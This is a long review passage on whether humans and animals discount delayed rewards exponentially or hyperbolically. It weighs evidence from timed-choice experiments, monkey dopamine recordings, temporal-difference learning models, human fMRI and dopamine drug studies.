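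Much research nevertheless assumes that discounting is hyperbolic and measures it by the hyperbola's parameter k. *A systematic review of delay discounting among workers* found that 9 of 16 studies used this measure, some alongside another measure. *Willingness to wait covaries with endogenous variation in cortisol* analysed 24,277 choices with a hyperbolic model and did not compare it with other shapes. A large data set analysed this way can show who is more patient, but it does not support the hyperbola over other shapes.

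### Choosing against the clock

The human studies above asked people to imagine delays of weeks or years. In *Humans Can Adopt Optimal Discounting Strategy under Real-Time Constraints* (2006), Schweighofer, Shishida and colleagues had 20 men wait for real money and found that their choices mostly fit exponential discounting.

On each trial, the participant chose between 5 yen and 20 yen. Each reward had a square on the screen, partly filled with coloured patches, and each button press added more patches to the chosen square. A step took 1.5 seconds, and the participant earned the reward when its square was full. An emptier square therefore meant a longer wait, and the starting number of patches varied from trial to trial. The participant had 700 steps for the whole task, about 17 minutes, so a long wait on one trial left less time for the others.

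The larger reward was four times the smaller, so in Mazur's slope test an exponential discounter should have a slope of 1 and a hyperbolic discounter a slope of 4. The average slope was 1.1. Schweighofer and colleagues also fitted both curves to the choices, and the exponential had a lower error (107, against 155 and 161 for two forms of the hyperbola). When they fitted the generalised hyperbola, which can take either shape, the fits were purely exponential for 14 participants, close to exponential for four and nearer to hyperbolic for two.

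The participants also discounted at about the rate that would earn the most money. The researchers calculated that the most profitable pattern of choices had a slope of exactly 1 and a discount rate of 0.25 per second, and the participants' average rate was 0.26. The best slope remained 1 when the researchers changed the rewards or the range of delays in their calculations.

This is because the participant gives up the same potential earnings for each second of waiting, whenever that second comes. Waiting for the larger reward is worthwhile if the extra 15 yen exceed what the participant could earn in the extra seconds. The choice therefore depends only on the difference between the two delays, as it does under exponential discounting.

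The experiment shows that people can avoid hyperbolic choices when such choices would cost them money, but it does not show that the participants valued delayed rewards along an exponential curve. A participant who subtracted a fixed amount of money for each second of delay, without discounting at all, would also have a slope of 1. A simple regression on the two delays, with no discount function, had an error of 95, lower than the exponential model's.

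Waiting seconds in this task differs from imagining a wait of months in several ways. A person who waits a year for 100,000 yen can earn other money in the meantime, whereas these participants could do nothing else until the square was full. They had also practised for at least one full session, so they had learned how waiting affected their earnings. They received all their money at the end, so choosing 5 yen quickly did not let them spend it sooner. Schweighofer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more impulsive when they got juice after each choice than when they collected points to exchange for juice later.

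The rates of discounting also differ greatly. At 0.26 per second, a reward loses half its value in under three seconds. On the curve fitted to Takahashi's Tokyo students, that takes about eight years if the delays are read in days. It would be surprising if one fixed discount function produced both. But short delays alone do not make choices exponential, since Mazur's pigeons also waited only seconds and their choices were not exponential.

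### What Takahashi proposed for learning

If people's choices follow a q-exponential, a learning model of those choices ought to produce one. In *Theoretical frameworks for neuroeconomics of intertemporal choice*, Takahashi (2011) says it is "still unknown" how to build hyperbolic discounting into reinforcement learning. Among his closing suggestions for research, he proposes finding ways to incorporate the q-exponential, because neuroscientists rely on reinforcement learning to interpret recordings from monkeys and images of human brains. He gives no update rule or simulation for a q-exponential learner. Kalenscher and Pennartz (2008) had already proposed a computational model, at the end of a review of the subject, meant to explain many of the oddities in how people and animals choose over time.

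The paper on American and Japanese students does contain a learning rule with a q in it, under the heading of neurocomputational models based on Tsallis's statistics. It is a rule for training a neural network. Ordinary training changes each connection in the direction that most reduces the network's error, E. The modified rule multiplies that change by

1/[1 + c(q − 1)E]

where c is a positive constant, and adds some random noise. With c = 1, q = 2 and an error of 9, the change is a tenth of its usual size. With q = 1, the multiplier disappears.

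This q differs from the q in the discount function. It is always at least 1, whereas the discount function's q is below 1 for someone whose impatience falls with delay. The rule contains no delay, reward or next state, so it doesn't affect how much a later reward counts. A network trained with it on ordinary TD predictions would still learn exponentially discounted values. The paper suggests that estimates of k and q from people's choices could inform future network models, but doesn't explain how either number would enter the learning rule.

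## What do dopamine recordings in monkeys show?

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. The relevant neurons are in the midbrain, mostly in two neighbouring areas, the substantia nigra and the ventral tegmental area. Their fibres run to the frontal cortex and to the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that helps animals learn and perform actions for reward. Experimenters can place a fine electrode beside one of these neurons in an awake monkey and count the neuron's impulses. According to *Updating dopamine reward signals* (Schultz, 2013), the neuron fires about three to five times a second at rest, and an unexpected drop of juice triggers a burst within a tenth of a second.

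### From the juice to the cue

Wolfram Schultz's laboratory in Fribourg, Switzerland, made the recordings that led to the TD interpretation. *Responses of Monkey Dopamine Neurons to Reward and Conditioned Stimuli* (Schultz, Apicella and Ljungberg, 1993) describes two monkeys learning three tasks of increasing difficulty. In each task, one light showed which of two levers to touch, and another was the signal to reach for it. The monkey received apple juice half a second after a correct touch.

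While the monkeys were still learning, 25% of 76 neurons responded to the juice. Once the monkeys had mastered the tasks, only 9% of 163 did. The share of neurons responding to the first light fell less, from 56% during learning to 44% afterwards. In other recordings, neurons fired less than usual when the monkey expected juice but did not get it.

None of the neurons kept firing through the wait between the two lights. In a trained TD learner, the value of a state climbs during a wait as the juice approaches, while the TD error stays at zero as long as nothing surprising happens. The neurons' activity therefore looked more like the error than the value. In 1993, Schultz and colleagues instead concluded that dopamine neurons take part in basic processes of attention and motivation.

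The theorists Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski proposed in *A framework for mesencephalic dopamine systems based on predictive Hebbian learning* (1996) that dopamine firing carries a TD error. Schultz, Dayan and Montague then compared the model with the monkey recordings in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997). The burst at the juice, its transfer to the cue and the dip when juice did not come all matched the TD errors in the juice example. The TD interpretation is still the standard account, though rival theories of dopamine now explain some of these responses differently.

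The sequence does not depend on exponential discounting. For a hyperbolic learner with k = 1 per step, the error at the tone would be about 0.2 instead of 0.66, and with no discounting at all it would be 1. The burst would still move to the tone either way, and a dip would follow missing juice. These first recordings were evidence for a prediction error, but they did not show how the prediction discounts delay.

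The recordings also did not fully match the simple TD rule. Under that rule, value moves back one state per trial, so during learning the error should pass through the pauses between the tone and the juice. Schultz (2010), in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, reports that the burst at the juice instead shrinks while the burst at the cue grows, with no burst moving between them. Some TD learners also behave this way because they keep a fading memory of the states they have just visited, so a single error can correct the values of all those states at once.

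### Juice that comes early or late

A later experiment in Schultz's laboratory tested whether the neurons' prediction includes the time of the reward. Monkeys touched a lever below one of two pictures and got juice exactly one second later. When the monkeys knew the pictures well, juice at the usual time did not change the neurons' firing. When the experimenters delayed the juice by half a second, 9 of 14 neurons fired less at the usual time and 8 of the 14 fired a burst when it arrived.

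When the juice came half a second early, 6 of 8 neurons fired a burst, but there was no dip at the usual time. The simplest TD model, in which each state is the time since the lever touch, wrongly predicts a dip. Early juice doesn't change the later states or their values, so the model still predicts juice at the one-second mark and produces a negative prediction error when none comes. To match the neurons, the model must move to a different state once the juice has come, one that predicts no more juice. A TD model's predictions therefore depend on how the modeller divides time into states as well as on the learning rule.

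### Fitting the error in numbers

The recordings described so far showed when dopamine neurons fire, but did not closely test whether the size of the response matches the size of the error. *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal* (Bayer and Glimcher, 2005) tested this with a task in which the reward kept changing. In each four-second trial, a monkey looked at a central light and chose when to move its eyes to a second one. It was rewarded only if it moved them during an unmarked part of the trial, and the reward was larger towards the end of that period. About every 100 trials, the experimenters moved the rewarded period without warning.

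They then calculated which weighted combination of the current reward and the ten before it best predicted a neuron's firing just after the outcome. The current reward had a large positive weight. Earlier rewards had negative weights, which shrank the further back the reward was and were close to zero beyond six or seven trials. In effect, the neurons compared the latest reward with an average of past rewards that gave recent ones the most weight. Reward history affected the firing of 44 of the 50 neurons.

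A simple learning rule produces such an average. If V is the expected reward and R is the one that arrives, then after each trial

V becomes V + α[R − V]

With α = 0.5, the latest reward contributes 1/2 of the new expectation, the one before it 1/4 and the one before that 1/8. These weights fall exponentially, and the neurons' weights did too, approximately. α sets how fast the weights on past rewards fall. The discount factor γ, which applies to future rewards, does not appear in this rule. The exponential weights therefore don't show that discounting is exponential, since a learner that discounted future rewards hyperbolically could average past rewards in the same way.

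The fit worked only for rewards that were better than expected or slightly worse. The neurons start at about five impulses a second, so their firing rate can't fall far, and after a large disappointment they stopped firing. Schultz responds that the length of the pause varies with the size of the disappointment, so counting impulses in a fixed period misses part of the signal.

The scale of the response can also change. In an experiment that Schultz describes, each cue signaled two equally likely amounts of juice. The larger amount of each pair produced the same burst, even though it differed tenfold between cues. The neurons appeared to divide the error by the spread of the rewards the cue had signaled, so the size of a burst is not always proportional to the size of the error.

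Bayer and Glimcher also found that the size of the error on one trial did not predict how the monkey changed its timing on the next. The neurons kept computing a prediction error while the monkeys apparently used other information to decide when to look. So even if dopamine responses and choices follow the same discount curve, that does not prove that one produces the other.

### Several rewards ahead

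A TD learner predicts a discounted sum of all future rewards, but most experiments give only one reward per trial. In *Dopamine neurons learn to encode the long-term value of multiple future rewards* (2011), Enomoto and colleagues tested whether dopamine signals reflect the full sum. A monkey chose among three buttons, one of which gave a reward. After finding that button by trial and error, it could earn two more rewards by pressing it again on the next two trials. The two monkeys whose dopamine neurons were recorded were right about 20% of the time on the first guess, usually right by the third, and right more than 90% of the time on the repeat trials.

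The table gives the value at the start of each trial, using slightly idealised chances and counting each reward as 1.

| Trial | Chance of reward | Next reward only (γ = 0) | Exponential, γ = 0.66 per trial | Hyperbolic, k = 0.6 per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 20% | 0.20 | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Second search | 50% | 0.50 | 1.74 | 1.76 |
| Third search | 100% | 1.00 | 2.10 | 2.08 |
| First repeat | 100% | 1.00 | 1.66 | 1.63 |
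| Second repeat | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the neurons predicted only the next reward, their responses to the light that started each trial should rise during the search and then stay high. If they predicted the whole series, the responses should peak at the third search and then fall, because fewer rewards remain. Enomoto reports that the responses did fall after the first and second rewards, although the next one was almost certain. This pattern appeared only after the monkeys had learned the schedule of rewards, which took months of training.

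To estimate γ for a neuron, the researchers simulated the task with TD learning, using many discount factors. They chose the one whose five values correlated best with the neuron's average responses on the five kinds of trial. They also fitted γ to the monkeys' licking before each outcome, a sign of how much reward an animal expects, and got 0.66. In his 2013 review, Schultz called the experiment the most complete match yet between dopamine responses and the TD model. The experiment is the most direct evidence in primates that dopamine neurons use the kind of prediction TD learning produces, a discounted sum over several rewards.

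It is much weaker evidence about the shape of the discounting. The model applies γ once per trial, however many seconds the trial lasts, and the series ends within five trials. As the last column of the table shows, a hyperbola with k = 0.6 per trial gives almost the same values as the exponential, with a correlation of 0.99 between them. Because the researchers chose γ by correlation, it would have been nearly impossible to distinguish the two using noisy neural responses. They also fitted only exponential discounting.

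The discount factors also varied widely between neurons. In *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals*, Enomoto, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020) later compared the discount factors of 51 of the dopamine neurons with their positions. Neurons deeper in the midbrain tended to have a higher γ, though depth explained only about 15% of the variation. The 24 shallower neurons fell into two equal groups, with average discount factors of 0.07 and 0.73. The 27 deeper ones formed a group of 18 averaging 0.43 and a group of nine averaging 0.96. A neuron with γ = 0.07 responds almost only to the next reward, while one with γ = 0.96 weights all three rewards almost equally. Some of this spread must be noise, as the researchers acknowledge, because a single neuron's firing varies from trial to trial.

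### Cues for longer delays

In *Influence of Reward Delays on Responses of Dopamine Neurons* (2008), Shunsuke Kobayashi and Wolfram Schultz trained two monkeys to associate different pictures with the same amount of juice after delays of 2, 4, 8 or 16 seconds. Every trial took 22 seconds, so a longer wait before the juice meant a shorter one after it. If longer delays had made the trials longer, the picture for 16 seconds would also have meant less juice per hour, and the neurons might have responded to that instead.

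For a TD learner, the error at an unexpected cue is the discounted value of the reward that the cue predicts. The dopamine responses to the four pictures should therefore show how reward is discounted at four delays.

The researchers first measured the monkeys' own discounting by adjusting the size of a sooner reward until the monkeys were indifferent between it and each later one. The table compares the approximate results with two curves, all as percentages of the value at 2 seconds.

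| Delay | Monkeys' choices | Hyperbolic, k = 0.25 per second | Exponential, γ = 0.89 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 seconds | 75% | 75% | 79% |
| 8 seconds | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 seconds | 25% | 30% | 20% |

The rounded results barely distinguish the two curves, and at 16 seconds the monkeys' choices lie halfway between them. The evidence for the hyperbola comes from the fits to the full data, where Schultz reports that the exponential did significantly worse. A delay of 60 seconds would have been a much stronger test, because the hyperbola would then give 9% and the exponential 0.1%.

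The dopamine responses to the pictures also shrank as the delay grew, and a hyperbola again fitted better than an exponential. Schultz wrote in his 2010 review that the effect of a longer delay was indistinguishable from that of a smaller reward. The monkeys had no choice to make when they saw these pictures, so comparing two offers did not produce the hyperbolic curve. The curve appeared in prediction alone, for which the standard TD rule requires an exponential.

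Kobayashi and Schultz raised an objection to this reading of their result. An average over neurons, like an average over people, could follow a hyperbola even if each one discounted exponentially at its own rate. The discount factors from the button task provide an example. If we give each of the 51 neurons its group's average γ, the mean weight on a reward is 0.51 after one trial, 0.35 after two and 0.28 after three. A hyperbola with k = 1 per trial gives similar weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.25, whereas a single exponential that started at 0.51 would fall to 0.13 by the third trial. Later work by Paul Masset and colleagues found that individual dopamine neurons did discount exponentially, each at its own rate, according to Harvard's department of molecular and cellular biology.

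Dopamine firing is also hard to convert into value. Schultz notes that the response to these pictures began with a component that hardly varied with delay, and only the later part tracked value. Suppose value falls exponentially with γ = 0.8 per second. The picture for 16 seconds is then worth 4% as much as the picture for 2 seconds. If every picture also produces a fixed burst equal to a tenth of the response to immediate juice, the response to the 16-second picture is 17% of the response to the 2-second picture. The fixed burst adds proportionally more to the responses at long delays, which makes an exponential look more like a hyperbola. An analysis must therefore separate the two parts of the response before it can reveal much about the curve's shape.

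### Juice after a long wait

The burst in response to the juice itself, by contrast, was bigger the longer the monkey had waited, even though the picture had signaled the juice every time.

In a TD model, discounting alone does not explain why the burst at the juice grows with delay. A trained learner's prediction is low when the picture appears and rises as the juice approaches. One step before the juice, the prediction is the same whether the wait was 2 seconds or 16, so the error at the juice should be zero in both cases. One of two explanations Schultz offers is that the brain might compare the full reward with the discounted value it predicted at the start. That would make the burst grow with delay, but it would also mean that the prediction did not rise during the wait, when in TD learning it should.

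The other explanation is that the monkey is less sure when the juice will come if the wait is longer. If its sense of time is off by 10%, it misjudges a 2-second wait by 0.2 seconds and a 16-second wait by 1.6 seconds. In the lever experiment, a shift of half a second was enough to cause a burst. Fiorillo, Newsome and Schultz (2008), in *The temporal precision of reward prediction in dopamine neurons*, directly supported this explanation by finding that the timing of the dopamine error signal became less precise as the delay between the cue and the reward increased.

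This account keeps the TD error but drops the chain of equal steps used in the juice example. After a long delay, the learner does not know exactly which state it is in, so the reward is still partly unexpected. Responses at the juice are therefore a poor guide to the discount function, because they reflect the effect of delay on timing as well as on value.

### Discounted value in the striatum and cortex

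Dopamine neurons send much of their output to the striatum, where neurons also respond to future rewards. In the button task, Enomoto and colleagues found a wider mix of discount factors among striatal neurons than among dopamine neurons, so the striatum does not seem to copy the dopamine signal unchanged. In the caudate nucleus, one part of the striatum, they identified three groups of neurons with average discount factors of 0.05, 0.58 and 0.95.

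*Single caudate neurons encode temporally discounted value for formulating motivation for action* (Hori, Mimura and colleagues, 2021) directly compared the two discount functions in the caudate. The monkey saw a picture indicating the amount of juice and the delay (0, 3.3 or 6.9 seconds), then had to release a bar at the right moment. It made more mistakes when the reward was small or distant, and the researchers used the error rate as a measure of motivation, inversely related to value. The error rate should rise in a straight line with delay if discounting is hyperbolic, because dividing by 1/(1 + kt) is the same as multiplying by 1 + kt, and should curve upwards if discounting is exponential.

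The straight line predicted the error rates better in all ten monkeys, although the exponential also fitted most of them well. Of the 100 caudate neurons that responded to the picture, 27 tracked discounted value calculated with the hyperbola, and 25 tracked it calculated with the exponential. When the researchers temporarily shut down this part of the caudate, the monkeys no longer combined amount and delay normally, but they still responded normally to differences in amount when there was no delay. This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that the region helps turn discounted value into motivation.

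Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, carry related signals when monkeys choose between rewards. In *Predeliberation activity in prefrontal cortex and striatum*, monkeys earned 0.4 ml of juice for looking at a red target and 0.26 ml for looking at a green one. A ring of yellow dots around each target showed the delay, which was up to 8 seconds. Kim, Cai and colleagues (2012) used a similar choice in *Prefrontal and Striatal Activity Related to Values of Objects and Locations* to study how neurons in the prefrontal cortex and striatum link a target's value to its position. *Valuation of uncertain and delayed rewards in primate prefrontal cortex* reports that a hyperbola described the monkeys' choices well and that prefrontal neurons often signalled the difference between the two targets' discounted values. Choosing requires this comparison, which a prediction error for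 a single cue does not provide.

Not every study finds neurons that combine delay and amount into one value, and *Neural dynamics underlying self-control in the primate subthalamic nucleus* (2023) describes the single-neuron evidence as mixed. Where such neurons exist, the caudate results suggest that researchers would find nearly the same number whichever of the two curves they assumed. Evidence that a monkey's brain predicts discounted reward and responds to errors in that prediction therefore supports TD learning in general, but not its constant discount factor.

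## What does human brain imaging show?

Researchers can rarely place electrodes in a healthy person's brain, so most human evidence about reward prediction comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The scanner detects changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, often about 3 mm across. These changes lag several seconds behind the neural activity that causes them. To look for a TD error, researchers run a TD model on the cues and rewards that a participant experienced and compute the error at every step of every trial. They smooth these errors over time to imitate the slow blood response, which gives a predicted time course called a regressor. They then test whether the signal in each voxel rises and falls with the regressor.

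The imaging signal does not show which neurons are active. Gregorios-Pippas, Tobler and Schultz (2009) point out in *Short-Term Temporal Discounting of Reward Value in Human Ventral Striatum* that much of it may come from synapses, where neurons receive input. A TD error measured in the striatum could therefore reflect input from dopamine neurons rather than anything the striatal neurons compute.

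### Prediction errors in the striatum

In *Temporal Prediction Errors in a Passive Learning Task Activate Human Striatum*, McClure, Berns and Montague (2003) gave 18 people squirts of juice in a scanner. At first, a yellow light came on six seconds before each squirt. After 49 of these pairings, they occasionally delayed the juice until ten seconds after the light.

In the left putamen, part of the striatum, the late juice produced a larger response than juice at the usual time. When juice did not come at six seconds, the signal there was lower than at a moment when the participants had no reason to expect any. Only the participants' expectations differed within each comparison, since the first involved the same juice both times and the second involved none. Neither difference appeared in ten other people, for whom a red light replaced the juice.

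McClure and colleagues compared types of event without calculating a TD error, so they did not need to choose a discount factor. The choice would have made no difference, because discounting does not change the errors when juice arrives unexpectedly or fails to arrive. It does change the error when the light appears, but the putamen showed no clear response to the light.

John O'Doherty and colleagues used a TD model in *Temporal Difference Models and Reward-Related Learning in the Human Brain* (2003). Their participants learned which abstract pictures came before a sweet taste. The model's prediction error correlated with activity in the ventral (lower) striatum and in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. A commentary in the same issue, *Principles of pleasure prediction* (2003), counted this experiment and the juice experiment among the strongest evidence so far that the prediction-error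 account of dopamine applies to people.

*Temporal Difference Models Describe Higher-Order Learning in Humans* (Seymour et al., 2004) studied pain instead of reward. Participants saw two pictures before each shock. The first made a strong or a weak shock more likely, and the second showed which it would be. If the first picture suggests a weak shock and the second a strong one, a TD model produces a prediction error at the second picture, before any shock. A model that learns only from final outcomes produces no error at that point. Activity in the ventral striatum correlated with the TD error.

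Both groups used the standard rule with a constant discount factor, but their experiments could not have tested this assumption. A reward that always follows its cue after the same delay gives only one point on the discount curve, which an exponential and a hyperbola can both fit. Seymour's task has two delays, one from each picture, but the second delay hardly helps. If both curves give a weight of 0.8 to an outcome one step away, then at two steps the exponential gives 0.64 and the hyperbola 0.67, a difference far too small to detect in a scanner.

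### A map of discount factors

In *Prediction of immediate and future rewards differentially recruits cortico-basal ganglia loops* (2004), Tanaka, Doya and colleagues looked for different discount factors in different parts of the brain. Tanaka's doctoral thesis, *Functional Model of Serotonin in Human Reward System Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2006), describes the method fully. Twenty people saw one of three shapes at a time and pressed one of two buttons, and their choice determined both the reward and the next shape. In some blocks of trials, one button gained about 20 yen at every shape. In others, the best strategy was to lose about 20 yen at two shapes in a row and then gain about 100 at the third.

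A learner needs a discount factor γ above 0.36 to find the second strategy. At the second shape, the participant can gain 20 yen or lose 20, so choosing the loss costs 40 yen. In return, it leads to a shape worth about 110 yen more than the one reached by pressing the other button. The loss is worthwhile if 110γ is greater than 40.

To calculate value, Tanaka took each visit to a shape and recorded the rewards the participant earned until that shape came back. The calculation treats this loop as if it would repeat forever. For a loop of three steps with rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃, it gives

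V = (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃)/(1 − γ³)

The value at each trial was the average over all earlier visits to the same shape. The table shows the formula's output for someone who has learned to accept the two losses.

| Discount factor | Before the first loss | Before the second loss | Before the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | −20 | 100 |
| 0.3 | −17 | 8 | 95 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 42 | 103 |
| 0.8 | 57 | 97 | 146 |
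| 0.9 | 159 | 199 | 243 |

The researchers repeated the calculation with six discount factors, from 0 to 0.99, and derived a TD error from each set of values. They then ran a separate regression for each discount factor and coloured every voxel by the discount factors that matched its activity.

In the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, activity in the lower front part matched values computed with low discount factors, and activity in the upper rear part matched those computed with high ones. The striatum showed a similar gradient, but for the TD error.

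The map is better evidence for a difference between short-term and long-term prediction than for a smooth gradient. In the table, the values for γ = 0.9 are all about 100 higher than those for γ = 0.8, but the regression fits the average level of each type of block, so a constant difference like this doesn't affect the fit. Once a participant has learned the task, the two discount factors therefore give almost the same prediction, and only the trials during learning can distinguish them. The map's colours also come from a statistical threshold uncorrected for the number of voxels tested, so the exact borders are less reliable.

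The results of an earlier experiment by the same group are partly consistent with this. Tanaka, Doya and colleagues, in *Different Cortico-Basal Ganglia Loops Specialize in Reward Prediction on Different Time Scales* (2003), scanned 18 people during a similar task with four positions. Activity in the ventral striatum matched the TD error at γ = 0, while activity in the upper outer part of the striatum matched value at γ = 0.9 and above. The clearest gradient was in the medial frontal cortex.

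Tanaka proposes that separate loops between the cortex and the striatum predict reward over different time scales, and that the chemical serotonin influences which loops guide behaviour. The group tested this in *Serotonin Differentially Regulates Short- and Long-Term Prediction of Rewards* by changing how much tryptophan, the raw material for serotonin, people had in their diet. The analysis again used six exponential discount factors. Activity in the ventral striatum followed short-term predictions most strongly when serotonin was low, and activity in the dorsal (upper) striatum followed long-term predictions most strongly when serotonin was high.

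Recordings from animals show nearly the opposite arrangement. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports recordings from rats that heard tones signalling different delays before a possible reward. The dopamine response fell fastest with delay in the upper outer striatum and slowest in the ventral striatum, in both exponential and hyperbolic fits. Enomoto and colleagues found a similar pattern in monkeys, with higher discount factors towards the bottom and middle of the midbrain. fMRI does not measure dopamine directly, so the human map need not match these recordings, but the disagreement makes it risky to treat that map as a map of dopamine's discount factors.

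All of Tanaka's regressors were based on exponential discounting, so the analysis could not rule out hyperbolic discounting. A range of discount factors is also compatible with hyperbolic behaviour, because many exponential learners together can discount hyperbolically, as Kurth-Nelson and Redish proposed.

### One value system or two?

In *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards* (2004), Samuel McClure and colleagues scanned 14 people as they chose between gift certificates worth $5 to $40, available anywhere from the same day to six weeks later. The ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and some connected areas were more active when one of the certificates was available immediately. Areas in the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex responded to every choice, and were relatively more active when people chose the later reward.

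The researchers concluded that one system gives special weight to immediate rewards while another evaluates rewards at any delay. They linked the first to the β parameter of quasi-hyperbolic discounting and the second to δ.

Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher disputed this in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice* (2007). Their participants chose between $20 immediately and a larger sum after a delay of up to six months. Kable and Glimcher fitted a hyperbola to each person's choices and used it to calculate how much that person valued the delayed sum. Activity in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with this value. Because the immediate reward was always $20, an area that responded only to immediate rewards should have been equally active on every trial.

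A single value signal can also explain the 2004 result. Suppose someone with k = 0.05 per day chooses between $20 today and $25 in two weeks. To them, these rewards are worth $20 and $14.70 today. If both rewards come two weeks later, they are worth only $11.80 and $10.40. A brain area that tracks value at any delay will therefore be more active during the choice that includes $20 today, even if it gives no special weight to immediate rewards.

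McClure's group repeated the experiment with juice and water in *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (2007). Thirsty participants chose, for example, between 2 ml now and 3 ml in five minutes. The brain areas that had responded more to immediate gift certificates also responded more when a drink was available immediately. When the researchers delayed all the drinks by ten minutes, the soonest ones no longer produced extra activity. This fits a system that responds to immediacy, but hyperbolic discounting also predicts a smaller difference, because the curve flattens as delays get longer.

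Kable and Glimcher replied with *An "As Soon As Possible" Effect in Human Intertemporal Decision Making* (2010), which compared choices that included an immediate reward with choices where both rewards were at least 60 days away. Activity in the disputed areas followed value in both cases and did not depend on whether an immediate reward was available. Participants also did not show the preference reversals that ordinary hyperbolic discounting predicts. Kable and Glimcher proposed that people discount hyperbolically from the soonest reward on offer. In the example above, the later $25 would be worth about 74% as much as the earlier $20, whether the $20 is available today or in two weeks.

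This evidence favours a shared value signal over a striatum that responds only to immediate rewards, but the lateral prefrontal cortex may still have a separate role. *Activity in dlPFC and its effective connectivity to vmPFC* (Hare, Hakimi and Rangel, 2014) found a lateral prefrontal area that was more active when people chose delayed rewards, even after accounting for how much they valued those rewards. The area's connection to a medial prefrontal area involved in valuation was related to discounting. Lateral areas might therefore influence the shared value signal without forming a second valuation system.

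Discounting effort may involve different brain areas from discounting reward. *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior* reports that activity in the medial prefrontal cortex rose with hyperbolically discounted reward, while activity in the front of the insula rose with hyperbolically discounted effort.

A single value signal that follows a hyperbola isn't enough to determine how the brain produced it, because a fast exponential process and a slow one could both feed into the same area.

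### Delays of a few seconds

The experiments on money used delays of days to months, whereas the monkeys had waited seconds. Gregorios-Pippas and colleagues tested people with delays closer to the monkeys'. Fifteen people learned four cues that predicted a picture of a £20 note after 4, 6, 9 or 13.5 seconds. They later received a small percentage of the total in cash. In the scanner they identified each cue by pressing a button but did not choose between rewards. In half the blocks, a shorter wait after the reward made up for a longer one before it, as in Kobayashi and Schultz's experiment with monkeys.

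Outside the scanner, the researchers measured how much immediate money each person considered equal to the delayed £20. Among the seven steepest discounters, the typical amount in one version of the task was £19.53 for a delay of four seconds and £7.97 for 13.5 seconds. Seven others hardly discounted. The ventral striatum's response to the cues shrank with delay in the first group but not in the second. Across all 15 people, differences in behavioural discounting accounted for just over half the variation in how steeply the striatal response fell with delay.

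The exponential and hyperbolic curves fitted the choices about equally well, but the exponential fitted the striatal responses slightly better. For the steep discounters, the exponential typically accounted for 92% of the variation across delays in one version, compared with 85% for the hyperbola, and 97% compared with 93% in the other.

With only four delays, this small advantage depends heavily on which response level is treated as zero, and fMRI has no natural zero. Suppose an immediate reward is worth 1 and value falls with delay along a hyperbola with k = 0.09 per second. If every measured response is too low by 0.3, the responses at the four delays follow an exponential almost exactly. In monkey dopamine neurons, the fixed burst at the start of each response causes the opposite distortion, making an exponential look more hyperbolic.

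The discount rate also depended on the amount of money. In a separate group of 13 people, the fitted exponential rate for the striatal response was 0.132 per second for £5 and 0.055 per second for £20. A standard TD learner cannot produce this difference because it uses one discount factor for all rewards.

When the note itself appeared, the striatal response was larger after longer delays, even in people who did not discount. It was also larger in people whose sense of the delays was less consistent. These results support the timing explanation for the similar bursts in monkeys, which is that a reward after a long wait is still partly a surprise.

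Discounting over seconds was far steeper than in choices about months, as in the timed task of Schweighofer and colleagues. Gregorios-Pippas and colleagues suggest that the brain adjusts its discounting to the range of delays at hand. If so, a discount factor estimated in one task depends on that task's delays as much as on the person.

### Changing dopamine with drugs

A drug that changes dopamine signalling can test whether dopamine affects choice, which brain imaging alone cannot do. *A process model account of the role of dopamine in intertemporal choice* (Soutschek et al., 2023) reanalysed an experiment in which 56 people chose between options such as 100 Swiss francs now and 250 in 60 days. Each person did this once after a placebo and once after amisulpride, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor, the D2 receptor.

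Amisulpride did not significantly change the steepness, k, of the hyperbola fitted to people's choices. The average logarithm of k was −2.07 with the drug and −2.19 with the placebo. The researchers then fitted a model that also used decision times, in which evidence builds up from a starting point until it reaches a threshold for one option. With amisulpride, differences in the amount of money had more influence on the build-up, and differences in delay had less influence on the starting point. Such effects can partly cancel out, which may help explain why earlier experiments disagreed about whether blocking dopamine makes people more patient.

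The best-fitting model compared the amounts with each other and the delays with each other. A version that first combined each option's amount and delay into a hyperbolic value fitted much worse (10,720 against 9,478, where lower is better). People may therefore choose as if they discounted hyperbolically without calculating a hyperbolic value for each option.

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and many patients take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors. *Neurobiology and clinical features of impulse control failure in Parkinson's disease* (Béreau, Krack and colleagues, 2019) reviews an experiment with delays of 7 to 28 seconds. The drugs made discounting steeper in patients with impulse control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, but not in others. In another experiment, with delays of up to six months, discounting was steeper even in patients without obvious disorders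 of this kind.

*Mesolimbic dopamine D2 receptors and neural representations of subjective value* reports that discount rates in healthy adults did not correlate significantly with a measure of D2 receptors in the striatum, midbrain or medial prefrontal cortex. Dopamine drugs can change choices about delayed rewards, but the effect depends on the person and the drug. These experiments measured how steeply people discount, which reveals little about whether the curve is exponential or hyperbolic.

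### What a correlation can establish

Brain activity can match a regressor even when the model behind it is wrong. *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?* (Wilson and Niv, 2015) calculates how much a wrong model affects the results. If a voxel follows one regressor but researchers analyse it using another with the same variance, they should expect to find the true effect multiplied by the correlation between the two regressors. When Wilson and Niv reanalysed two data sets using different learning rates, even badly wrong rates hardly changed the results. A later reply, *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI*, argues that accurate fitting does matter in computational psychiatry, which uses such models to study mental illness.

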